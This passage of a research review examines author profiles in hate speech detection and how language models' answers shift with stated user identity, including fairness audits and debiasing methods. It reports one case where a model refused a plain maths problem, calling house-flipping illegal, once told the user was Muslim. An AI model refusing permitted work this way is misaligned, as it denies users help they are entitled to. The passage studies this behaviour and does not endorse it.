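|---|---|---|
| 2019 follower-graph study, text only | 72.28 | 72.09 |
| Follower profile only | 0.61 | 70.88 |
| Text and follower profile | 75.09 | 82.47 |
| 2019 convolutional study, text only | 75.28 | 71.38 |
| Text and follower profile | 78.15 | 82.61 |
| Text and convolutional profile | 79.49 | 84.44 |

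In their 2021 review, Mishra and colleagues contrast these gains with the effect of gender information, which raised F1 on the same collection only from 73.89 to 73.93. They say graph profiles raised F1 for the two classes from about 72 to 79.49 and 84.44, but the starting figure comes from one study and the final figures from the other. Over the convolutional study's own text-only classifier, the gains were 4.2 points for racism and 13.1 for sexism. The review also reports gains elsewhere, such as on a French gaming website, where a classifier that used social ties reached an F1 of 89, compared with 81 for one that used the content of the comments.

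The review attributes the gains to the wider context that a social graph provides. However, the follower profile alone detected sexist tweets almost as well as the text did. It failed on racist tweets because only five people had written them, and those people either had few ties or were connected to people who wrote other kinds of tweets.

The design of the best classifiers also counts against the review's explanation. They were logistic regressions that received the text features and the profile side by side, so for each label they computed:

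score = text score + author score

This approach shifts every prediction for a person without changing the effect of any word, as does the version of Lynn and colleagues' method that only added author scores. Such a classifier can't learn that "women can't drive" means something different when a woman writes it.

Some of the gain also came from using the author's contacts as a substitute for conversation missing from the data. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019), in *Tackling Online Abuse*, point out that the annotators considered the wider discussion, which the published collection leaves out. One tweet labelled sexist does little more than call a woman's response "pretty terrifying". The text-only classifier missed it, and the follower profile corrected the mistake.

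The surrounding conversation would be better evidence than information about the author. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), researchers have mostly had detectors judge posts without context. Some have added the conversation or background knowledge, neither of which requires a profile of the author.

### Models that remember authors

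In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete found that two users wrote about 65% of all the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy collection. One wrote 96% of the racist tweets, and the other wrote 44% of the sexist ones.

A program could exploit this without learning anything about abuse, by labelling everything by the first user racist, everything by the second sexist and all other tweets harmless. Arango and colleagues put its F1 at 87. If the two users posted nothing harmless, their percentages imply F1 scores of about 98 for racism, 61 for sexism and 92 for harmless tweets, an average of 84. The best graph-based classifier averaged 85.4 over the same three classes on a slightly different version of the collection, so recognising two people would be almost enough to match it.

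Even a text-only classifier can learn to recognise authors by their favourite topics, hashtags and phrases. Arango and colleagues tested two neural classifiers whose published F1 scores were above 93. Both scores were too high because information from the test tweets had leaked into training. Without the leak, their macro-F1 scores were 73.1 and 79.6.

The researchers then divided the tweets so that nobody had tweets in both the training and the test data. Macro-F1 fell to 43.9 and 34.9, and the classifiers found only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the later test combined racism and sexism into one class. But the classifiers missed at least 84% of the hateful tweets by new authors, which is too many for them to be useful in moderation.

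Developers should therefore exclude test users from the training data if they want to know how a detector will classify posts by new users. This matters even more with author profiles, since a profile of 200 numbers can identify an author almost as well as a name. The convolutional study split its tweets at random, so it tested the classifier on some authors whose other tweets were in the training data. It also computed each author's word list from all of their tweets, including the test tweets.

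Training on more varied authors also helps. Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another collection. The new training set was less than half as large, but on a third collection it raised F1 for hateful tweets from 21 to 53 for one classifier and from 22 to 62 for the other. Differences between collections remain a problem, however. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews studies in which macro-F1 dropped by about 30 points when a classifier was tested on a new dataset.

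Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of that third collection which tweets came from the same user. The organisers declined, citing privacy and arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language and not on users. But without author identifiers, nobody can ensure that a person's tweets stay on one side of the training-test split. Developers need these identifiers to test a blind classifier properly, even though the classifier never receives them.

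### Profiling by past tweets

Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, measured how much of the benefit of a profile remains when the test authors are new. They gave a classifier the tweet to be judged and an average of its author's latest 20 tweets, then compared this classifier with a text-only version under both ways of dividing the data. The table shows F1 without and with the past tweets.

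| Tweets to detect | Split by tweet | Split by user |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist, Waseem and Hovy collection | 70.7 → 81.9 | 37.8 → 40.8 |
| Hateful, a collection of about 25,000 tweets | 33.6 → 34.1 | 31.0 → 30.3 |
| Hateful, the mixed collection by Arango and colleagues | 76.4 → 79.8 | 68.5 → 69.8 |

For sexist tweets, the gain from author information shrank from 11.2 points to 3.0 when the test authors were new to the classifier. The classifier used the same 20 tweets from an author whichever of their tweets it was judging, so the average of those 20 worked like an identifier. The remaining 3 points may come from useful context. Chaudhry and Lease give the example of a remark about women's pay that became easier to classify because the author had earlier posted "#FeminismIsAwful". However, some of the 20 tweets may have been newer than the tweet being judged, and a real moderation system could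 not have used those.

The second collection showed almost no benefit, perhaps because 28% of its tweets came from authors with five or fewer past tweets available. Twitter users had deleted so many tweets that only six racist ones remained in the Waseem and Hovy collection, so the study provides no evidence about racism there. Chaudhry and Lease also did not break down their results by social group.

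Supporters of profiles can fairly object that splitting by user is too strict, because the same people post on a platform every day. If someone has posted a hundred racist comments, using that history does make the next prediction more accurate. But it may also lead a detector to wrongly remove that person's harmless comments, so researchers should measure false alarms on those comments separately. They could train on each person's older comments, test on newer ones and also report results for new users.

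### The same comment from two authors

Suppose that two people reply "Typical. Who let her near a microphone?" to a video of a politician. An invented detector removes comments that it considers more than 50% likely to be abusive. It computes:

score = text score + 3 × (share of contacts' comments that moderators removed − 0.1)

The formula from the sarcasm example turns scores into probabilities, so the text score of −0.4 alone would mean a 40% chance of abuse. Moderators have removed 40% of the comments by the first author's contacts, which raises the score to −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. The probability is then 62%, and the detector removes the comment. Moderators have removed only 2% of the comments by the second author's contacts, which lowers the score to −0.4 − 0.24 = −0.64. The probability is then 35%, and the comment stays up.

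People with such contacts may post more abuse on average, but the first author may follow them to argue with them or know them from a football club. The detector would still rate every comment by this author as more likely to be abusive.

The record of an author's contacts can also pass on bias from an earlier filter. Suppose that 5% of comments are abusive in both group A and group B, and that the earlier filter caught them all but also wrongly removed 2% of A's harmless comments and 10% of B's because of their dialect. The filter therefore removed 6.9% of A's comments and 14.5% of B's. If people's contacts mostly belong to their own group, the new detector gives a comment with a text score of −0.08 a 46% probability of abuse when it comes from a typical member of A and 51% when it comes from a typical member of B, and removes it only in the second case. That removal then counts against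 the author's contacts, so the bias grows.

In principle, homophily could also reduce bias. Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale (2021), in *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection*, argue that a person's network can show that they belong to a community that uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. They trained several models to identify hateful users among 4,972 labelled Twitter accounts. The most accurate models combined each user's features with those of the people they retweeted. The best model had a false positive rate of zero among African-American users.

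This result is the most direct evidence in favour of social graphs, since it concerns the group that text-only detectors often flag wrongly. But the data included only 136 African-American users. Even if all of them were harmless and all were in the test, a measured false-positive rate of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.2%. The model labelled users, not individual comments, so the result doesn't show how often it would misjudge a single comment.

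### Judging comments rather than people

The 2021 review by Mishra and colleagues lists five considerations for developers who use author information: generalisation, dataset bias, observability, privacy and purpose.

The review warns that a detector relying on a trait such as gender or race may give every comment from a group the same label. It describes patterns learned from social graphs as safer. It also warns against datasets that cover few demographic groups, take most of their comments from a few people, or include only a person's abusive comments. The Waseem and Hovy dataset relies on a few people to an extreme degree, so results from it are poor evidence that graph profiles generalise safely.

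Observability is the risk that outsiders can work out how a detector treats a community. They could then report harmless comments by that community's members, expecting the detector to classify the comments as abusive. Privacy is a concern because a detailed profile may reveal someone's beliefs and social role, and publishing the profile could identify them.

Mishra and colleagues prefer detectors that use author information to judge a comment over ones that label the author as abusive. A platform that labels people might exclude someone from a conversation where they are trying to make amends. This preference is reasonable but offers little protection if the author score is large. With an author score of 0.9, as in the example above, the detector removes any comment it would rate at least 29% likely to be abusive from its text alone. With a score of 3, the threshold is below 5%, which is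 close to a ban. Developers could limit the author score to between −0.4 and 0.4, which would keep the threshold between 40% and 60% for everyone.

The review also recommends telling users which rule they broke, but no platform rule forbids having the wrong contacts.

### Account history in moderation

Platforms have practical reasons to consider an author's record. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which 6% of users sent half the Islamophobic tweets. From that year, Twitter increasingly suspended accounts instead of only removing tweets. Chaudhry and Lease quote Facebook researchers who wrote in 2020 that users and groups with past violations may be more likely to commit others. They argue that platforms shouldn't ignore such a strong signal, given the cost of moderation.

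If a moderator has already decided that a comment breaks the rules, the author's previous offences are a reason for a longer suspension. Using them to decide whether the comment breaks the rules is harder to justify, because a wrong decision in the past then makes another one more likely.

Chaudhry and Lease ask how someone who has reformed could overcome an old profile. They suggest giving older tweets less weight or ignoring all but recent ones. If a removal lost half its weight every six months, for example, it would count for one sixteenth after two years. They also consider the opposite problem significant, because suspended users often open new accounts. A detector that relies on history has no record to use for a new account, but it still counts old posts against a reformed user who keeps the same one.

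### Adapting to the communities under attack

Developers can also adapt a detector to the people targeted by abuse, without using any information about who wrote it. Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024), in *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*, tried this for four groups: Black people and LGBTQ people in Afrikaans, and LGBTQ people and Ukrainian war victims in Russian. They used federated learning, in which each user's device trains a model on its own data and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them into a shared model. The experiment used four simulated devices, each representing one group.

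To personalise the model, the researchers kept up to four of its final parts private to each group and shared the rest. With 15 training sentences per group, this lowered F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.14 for the Afrikaans detector of hate against Black people and raised it by 0.06 for the Russian detector of hate against LGBTQ people. Averaged over the groups and amounts of training data, the change ranged from −0.05 to zero, depending on the model and how much of it was private. Adding small private components throughout the model worked no better on average.

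Sharing was more useful, beating separately trained detectors in all four cases, by 0.01 to 0.06, with nine training sentences per group. Ye and colleagues still consider personalisation promising because it keeps more of the model on the user's device. They also suggest that it may help more with more groups, since their experiment had only four.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, found a similar advantage in learning from many groups. They had eight language models write comments about 34 groups in the voices of invented personas, some based on hateful posts from the forum 4chan and others taken from a general collection. Six automated judges then labelled the comments. The personas only made the training data more varied, and the finished detectors received no information about the author.

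Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of a small language model on 12 groups for which the model detected hate poorly. The table shows the average F1 for these groups and the scores for three of them.

| Hate against | No extra training | Trained on that group | Trained on all 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
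| Average of 12 groups | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Training on all groups worked better for each of the 12 than training on a single group. However, the all-group version had about 67,000 training comments and each single-group version about 2,000, so the amount of data could explain the difference. In a separate test with 10,000 comments from one language model, training on 34 groups instead of five raised average F1 over four benchmarks. The paper gives this gain as 6.7 points in its text but 2.3 in a table. Both figures favour variety, but the test measured average performance, not results for the weakest groups.

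The group comparison also used test comments written by language models, and these may be easier to classify than comments written by people. Still, a single generic detector improved for all 12 groups without author profiles, so developers should try more varied training data before collecting information about authors.

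## How language models change their answers when told who the user is

The classifiers described so far mostly had to learn from labelled examples before they could use a profile. A general language model needs no such training. A developer can ask it in plain English whether a comment is hateful and add a sentence about the person who wrote it. This makes personalisation easy, but the developer has little control over how much that sentence affects the answer.

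### Personalising through the prompt

A language model receives a user's profile as extra text before the question. The developer can put the profile in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see, and a memory feature can add facts saved from earlier sessions. Even without either, the conversation so far contains clues about the user, such as their dialect and favourite subjects.

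Small changes in wording can determine how a model uses a user's profile. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) found that models often answered as if they were the user. When the user was a senior citizen, one model began a maths answer with "Let's see, my dear". This confusion appeared in 76.9% of checks when the system prompt contained only "I am" and an identity. It disappeared when the prompt began with "You are a helpful assistant", and the model still identified the user correctly in 92.3% of checks. The researchers used the second prompt in their main experiments; the first would have partly measured how well a model plays a senior citizen.

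### Questions that have the same answer for everyone

The result of dividing 44 by 4 doesn't depend on who asks. For questions like this, a model should give each answer the same probability whatever the profile:

p(answer | profile A, question) = p(answer | profile B, question)

Other questions need different answers for different users. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) mention in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* that extreme tiredness with nausea is not an emergency for most men but is a heart attack symptom for many women. Age can matter too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to avoid romantic roleplay with users under 18 and to apply stricter limits for them on subjects such as eating disorders.

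Those limits apply to anyone the system knows or predicts to be under 18, so a wrong prediction either applies them to an adult or fails to apply them to a teenager.

A hate speech label that changes with the user's profile isn't always wrong, because the right label for a reclaimed slur can depend on the speaker. A threat to shoot someone, however, is equally hateful in any dialect.

### Hate speech labels and the speaker's ethnicity

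In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) measured how often such labels change. They asked four language models to classify 3,000 sentences from Twitter, 4chan and Reddit, 600 of them hateful. They then repeated the test with an explicit or implicit marker of the speaker's ethnicity. The explicit marker was an introduction such as "The Indian person said". For the implicit marker, the language model Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentence in a dialect. The ethnicities tested were African-American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean.

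The table shows how often the label flipped, from hateful to harmless or the other way, for two of the five ethnicities.

| Model | Stated African American | Stated British | African-American dialect | British dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

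All four models flipped more labels when told the speaker was African-American than when told the speaker was of any other ethnicity. The difference was large for the smallest model but small for GPT-4-turbo, which flipped about 70 labels for African-American speakers and 55 for British ones. Dialect had a larger effect than stated ethnicity in every model except Llama-3-8B.

The figures for dialect probably overstate the problem, because the rewriting sometimes changed what a sentence meant. In one example, a hateful sentence about wanting to shoot children became a British complaint about "young whippersnappers" who deserved a bashing. Llama-3-8B labelled the new version harmless, which is debatable but isn't simply a reaction to dialect. In 372 of the 15,000 rewrites, the program returned a refusal instead of a sentence. If the researchers left these in, each refusal to rewrite a hateful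 sentence would normally count as a flip, because a classifier would usually label the refusal harmless.

Two controls would have helped. Rewriting the sentences in different words but the same dialect would have shown how many labels flip after any paraphrase, and introducing each sentence with "A person said" would have shown the effect of presenting it as a quotation.

A flip rate also doesn't show who is harmed. Malik and colleagues report that when the models had originally called a sentence harmless, African-American and Jamaican markers were the most likely to change the label to hateful. Wrongly flagging African-American English is a known problem, and here it appears in general language models. But the two larger models rarely made this change, and the paper is inconsistent about whether harmless or hateful labels flipped more often overall.

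### Accuracy and refusals across 31 identities

Vijjini and colleagues tested language models as assistants, describing the user with one of 31 identities, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "senior citizen". They measured utility as accuracy on general knowledge, maths or programming questions, and safety as how often the model declined requests it should refuse, from dirty jokes to instructions for making a bomb.

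In one case, a model received a maths problem about a man who buys a house, repairs it and wants to know his profit. Without a profile it calculated an answer. When the prompt said that the user was Muslim, it objected that flipping a house was illegal and could lead to fraud. A single answer could be a fluke, so the researchers summarised the variation across all identities:

personalisation bias = √(average of ‖*f*(*u*) − *μ*‖² over identities *u*)

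Here *f*(*u*) contains the model's safety and utility scores for identity *u*, and *μ* contains the average scores. Suppose there are only two identities, one with a safety score of 80 and a utility score of 70, and the other with 84 and 73. The averages are 82 and 71.5, and each identity's scores are 2.5 points from them, so the bias is 2.5. Across the open-weight models in the study, the bias ranged from 1.63 to 4.76.

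Stating any identity for the user lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on general knowledge but raised GPT-4o's. Mixtral, an open-weight model, became considerably less accurate with every identity. Calling the user a minor usually made models refuse more unsafe requests, while calling the user non-binary tended to make them refuse fewer.

The bias score measures only how much a model's results differ between identities. A model that lost exactly 10 points for every identity would score zero, although personalisation had made its results worse for everyone. The score also counts extra caution with minors as bias, even when that caution is appropriate.

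Vijjini and colleagues also compared three models at different stages of training. Variation in accuracy between identities grew most during instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. It rose from 1.13 to 1.25 in one case and from 1.54 to 2.21 in another. Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that this stage also causes the bias in models that judge texts as a member of a group would. But the models Vijjini and colleagues compared also became more accurate during instruction tuning. The accuracy of a model that mostly guesses cannot fall much further, so its scores may vary less for that reason alone.

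### User memory and emotional understanding

Memory features can tell a model much more about a user than a single identity. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models detailed user profiles and tested how well the models understood other people's emotions. A typical question describes Kevin, who unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and asks what he is most likely to feel. The answer, joy, shouldn't depend on who is asking. The researchers asked human annotators whether people with different backgrounds would reasonably answer differently, and removed nine of the 42 questions on that basis.

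Each of the 30 profiles has an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. In one profile's advantaged version, the user is a history professor at an Ivy League university who owns a Georgian townhouse. In the disadvantaged version, the user teaches part-time at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for research materials. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

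| Model | No profile | Advantaged profiles | Disadvantaged profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Fang and colleagues report significant changes in 11 of the 15 models. Ten got worse and only GPT-OSS improved. In the models that declined most, most of the loss came from having any profile. Llama 3.2 lost about 20 points with an advantaged profile and less than 3 more with a disadvantaged one. When the researchers read the reasoning behind wrong answers, they found that most models had given the user's circumstances too much weight.

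The differences between profiles are smaller but still matter. Six models did significantly better with advantaged profiles (DeepSeek-R1 by 5 points), and Qwen2.5 did significantly better with disadvantaged ones.

Some of the changes called significant are tiny, such as a fall from 54.5% to 54.1% in one small model. With only 33 questions in the test, such a small change is weak evidence about how the model would answer other questions. One comparison also seems to mix two versions of the test, because Claude 3.5 Haiku's score of 69.05% without a profile equals 29 correct answers out of 42, and no number of correct answers out of 33 gives that percentage.

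A second experiment used 81 simpler profiles that combined age, gender, religion and race. Mistral Large V2 was 6.1 points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian ones, and 3.4 points more accurate for users over 65 than for middle-aged ones. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 was 4.7 points less accurate for users over 65 than for middle-aged ones. Compared with men, non-binary users got answers that were 1.8 points more accurate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.0 points less accurate from Qwen3 4B, with each model running in one of its two modes. In a related test of emotional advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse for women than for men, and the difference shrank by about two thirds when the model reasoned before answering.

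No group did worse with every model, so a developer can't assume another company's audit applies to its own system. The paper's main text describes Qwen3 4B as much better for Muslim and non-binary users, but the detailed results in its appendix show lower scores for both.

### The same identity conveyed in different ways

In all of these experiments, researchers had to choose how to tell the model who the user was. Weeber and colleagues tested whether that choice matters. They told seven models about a user's age, gender or race by stating it, giving a typical name, or adding an earlier conversation. The statement or name appeared in either the system prompt or the user's message, and the conversation was either real or written by a language model. The questions covered medical and legal advice, salaries, false health claims, quarrels from Reddit and political writing.

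Each way of conveying identity gave 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight tasks and three traits. The researchers counted how many showed a significant difference between groups:

| How the model learned about the user | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |
| Real earlier conversation | 9 of 24 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |

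The strongest effect thus came from stating the user's gender or race before an unrelated question, which users rarely do. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the model treats such a statement as a request for a personalised answer. They conclude that tests that use explicit statements may overestimate the effect of personalisation.

Which groups differed also depended on the method. Nine comparisons showed a significant difference after real conversations, and another method produced exactly the same differences in only two of them. On the Reddit quarrels and the political writing, statements and conversations gave opposite results for Black and white users.

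The result for conversations also calls for caution, because the researchers used only five conversations per group and didn't control their topics. If two of the five young people had asked about divorce, the model might have reacted to that topic rather than to the users' age. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) cites parallel work in which the topic of a conversation was an important predictor of the advice that followed.

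Tonneau and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 14.8 million prompts, that included dialect. They asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models for medical, legal and salary advice, and measured how much each answer changed when they added a sign of the user's race. The changes depended more on the kind of sign than on the race it indicated. With the same kind of sign, the changes for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98. For users of the same race but with different kinds of sign, the correlation was only 0.66.

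The conclusions about bias therefore depended on the kind of sign used to indicate who the user was. For race, in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, one kind of sign led to higher outcomes for Black users and another led to lower ones, by margins too large to be chance. An audit using only one kind would have found a racial difference in the opposite direction from the majority result 32% of the time. The majority result isn't necessarily right, but an audit whose findings depend this much on its method can't establish whether a model favours a group.

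The researchers then asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. When it guessed that a user was Black, its salary suggestion differed by about $1,239, while the race the researchers had meant to convey made no significant difference.

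Dialect could change the advice even when a model did not guess the user's race. OLMo2, one of the small models, never inferred from African-American English that a user was Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers. OLMo2 seems to have reacted to the wording itself. Readability also predicted the answers in all nine combinations, although *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) notes that it explained only a small part of the variation.

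### Which earlier results still hold

These findings don't overturn the earlier experiments, but they limit what we can conclude from them. Vijjini and colleagues measured the effect of telling a model that the user was Muslim. Their result is poor evidence of how the model treats a Muslim who never mentions religion. Similarly, the 6-point loss for Muslim users of Mistral Large V2 applies to profiles that state a religion. If a name or a conversation had suggested the user's religion instead, it might have had no effect or the opposite one.

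However, when a system remembers what users say about themselves, tests that state the user's identity are closer to normal use than tests that use a typical name. A user may mention once that she is a single mother, and the system may then put that fact before every later question. The profiles in *The Personalization Trap* are still extreme, since each describes a life of nearly unbroken privilege or hardship. Saved memories are likely to include unrelated details too, such as a fondness for pasta or a half-finished coding project, and none of these studies measured how much such details weaken the effect.

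Malik and colleagues found that dialect affected the larger models more than a stated ethnicity did. Tonneau and colleagues partly support this, as they also found that dialect affected models differently from every other sign of the user's identity. Telling a model to disregard the user's race may not help if it is reacting to grammar and vocabulary.

### OpenAI's tests of fairness to users

Developers can test their models on real conversations, which outside researchers rarely have. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether ChatGPT treated users differently because of their names. They generated replies to the first message of a chat as if the user had different names, such as Ashley or Anthony, and used a language model to compare the replies. The study covered six OpenAI models and millions of chats.

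Comparing single replies isn't enough, because a chatbot can answer the same person differently each time. If a model says "yes" 90% of the time whoever asks, two of its answers will still differ in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Eloundou and colleagues therefore used a net rate:

net stereotyping = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that reverse it

Suppose that in 60 of 10,000 pairs the model suggests engineering to the man and teaching to the woman, and in 50 it does the opposite. The net rate is the difference between the two shares, 0.1%. If the variation were purely random, the two shares would be about equal and the net rate would be close to zero.

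The net rate for gender was below 0.1% over random English prompts. It was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% in story writing for GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model. The researchers found no significant differences in the accuracy or clarity of replies by gender or race. They also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce replies that score well, and found that it made the biases 3 to 12 times smaller.

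This looks more reassuring than the results of Vijjini and colleagues, but it doesn't contradict them, because OpenAI tested names, which had almost no effect when Weeber and colleagues put them in the system prompt. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that information other than names probably also affects fairness. The language model that judged the replies agreed with people less well about racial stereotypes than about gender stereotypes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, a news report on the study, noted that newer models were generally less biased but that ChatGPT's memory feature appeared able to increase gender bias.

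OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6 describes more than 600 conversations in which the user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates the differences between replies for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown a lot of bias. It considers them about ten times harder than normal use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in everyday chats.

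That division is questionable for a new model. Because the prompts target the weaknesses of GPT-4o-mini, another model may do better on them and still have weaknesses elsewhere. The test also covers only stereotypes linked to gendered names, so it can't detect the problem Fang and colleagues found, where a remembered life story makes the answer to an unrelated question less accurate.

Independent tests cover more kinds of profile but older systems. The newest model in the studies above is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Larger and newer models gave steadier answers in the hate speech experiment, so current ones may well do better, but that experiment didn't involve memory.

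### Teaching a model to ignore an irrelevant profile

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. When Vijjini and colleagues told Llama-3.1 8B that its reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity, the model's bias score fell from 3.53 to 1.84. But such prompts often lowered overall utility, so some of the reduction in bias may have come from doing worse for everyone. The instruction could also remove the extra caution that is appropriate when the user is a minor.

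Preference training changes the model itself. The method in these studies, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Vijjini and colleagues applied it to a version of Mistral 7B, adding random identities to the prompts to teach the model to prefer the same answers for everybody. The bias score fell from 3.60 to 3.17. Preference training without the identities lowered it to 3.27, so the identities accounted for little of the drop.

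Fang and colleagues designed their answer pairs to counter bias. The preferred answer had to be correct, show no influence from the profile and state that the profile was irrelevant, while the rejected answer was wrong. They trained two small models on 500 of these pairs.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional understanding | 53.3% → 63.7% | 59.1% → 60.3% |
| Lead of advantaged profiles | 5.5 → −2.3 points | 1.7 → 0.4 points |
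| General knowledge | 55.7% → 62.4% | 59.6% → 66.4% |
| Following instructions | 59.5% → 55.4% | 60.9% → 58.8% |

The gap between profiles shrank in both models, although in Gemma it now favours disadvantaged users. Both models also became worse at following instructions, perhaps because they had learned to dismiss part of the prompt. Learning to ignore profiles may not have caused the gains in accuracy, because every rejected answer was wrong and so the models also practised choosing correct answers. Training another copy of each model on the same questions without profiles would separate the two effects.

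### Personalising for people with uncommon preferences

Ignoring the profile doesn't work when users want different things. Many developers use reward models, which learn from people's choices between two replies and then score new ones. A personalised reward model also receives a profile. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that such models still predict the choices of people with uncommon preferences much less accurately, and proposed a way to help these people without harming the majority.

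A reward model *r* usually learns by minimising this loss for each choice:

loss = −log *σ*(*m*), where *m* = *r*(chosen reply) − *r*(rejected reply)

The formula *σ*, from the sarcasm example, turns the margin *m* into the probability that the user prefers the chosen reply. Every choice counts equally, so common preferences dominate the total.

PAFO first trains a model on everyone, which mostly learns the majority's preferences. It then trains a copy further on each minority group, producing a specialist for that group. Finally, it trains a single model to match both the users' real choices and the specialists' predictions:

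total loss = *α* × loss on real choices + (1 − *α*) × loss against the specialist for the user's group

A margin of 2 from a specialist means an 88% probability that the user prefers the first of two replies. If the single model gives the same pair a margin of 0, which means a probability of 50%, training moves that probability towards 88%. The finished model receives a code for the user and some of their past choices, but no group label.

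Zhao and colleagues tested this on two datasets, which they adapted to contain majority and minority preferences. In PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among other users. In DSP, it was three types of user, each 5% of the total. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the user's choice.

| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
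|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO (personalised) | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority counted more heavily | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The generic model did worse than chance for the minority in DSP, presumably because it predicted what the majority would choose. On PersonalLLM, GPO widened the gap between the majority and the minority from 31 points to 55. It raised the majority's score by about 1 point and lowered the minority's by almost 23. P-RLHF improved both groups' scores on the same data, so the harm depends on the method of personalisation.

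PAFO meets the rationality condition for these broad groups, apart from a negligible drop of 0.04 points for the DSP majority. But its advantage over P-RLHF, the personalised model it builds on, is modest. Judging by the percentages, the PersonalLLM minority test probably contained about 300 choices, so the gain of 4.7 points would be 14 more correct predictions. The DSP figure combines three minority types and could hide a loss for one of them.

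PAFO's groups depend on preferences, so a demographic group would benefit only to the extent that its members share uncommon preferences. A member who disagrees with the rest of the group could still get the wrong specialist's prediction during training. PAFO also uses a list of numbers learned for each known user, so it still has the cold start problem.
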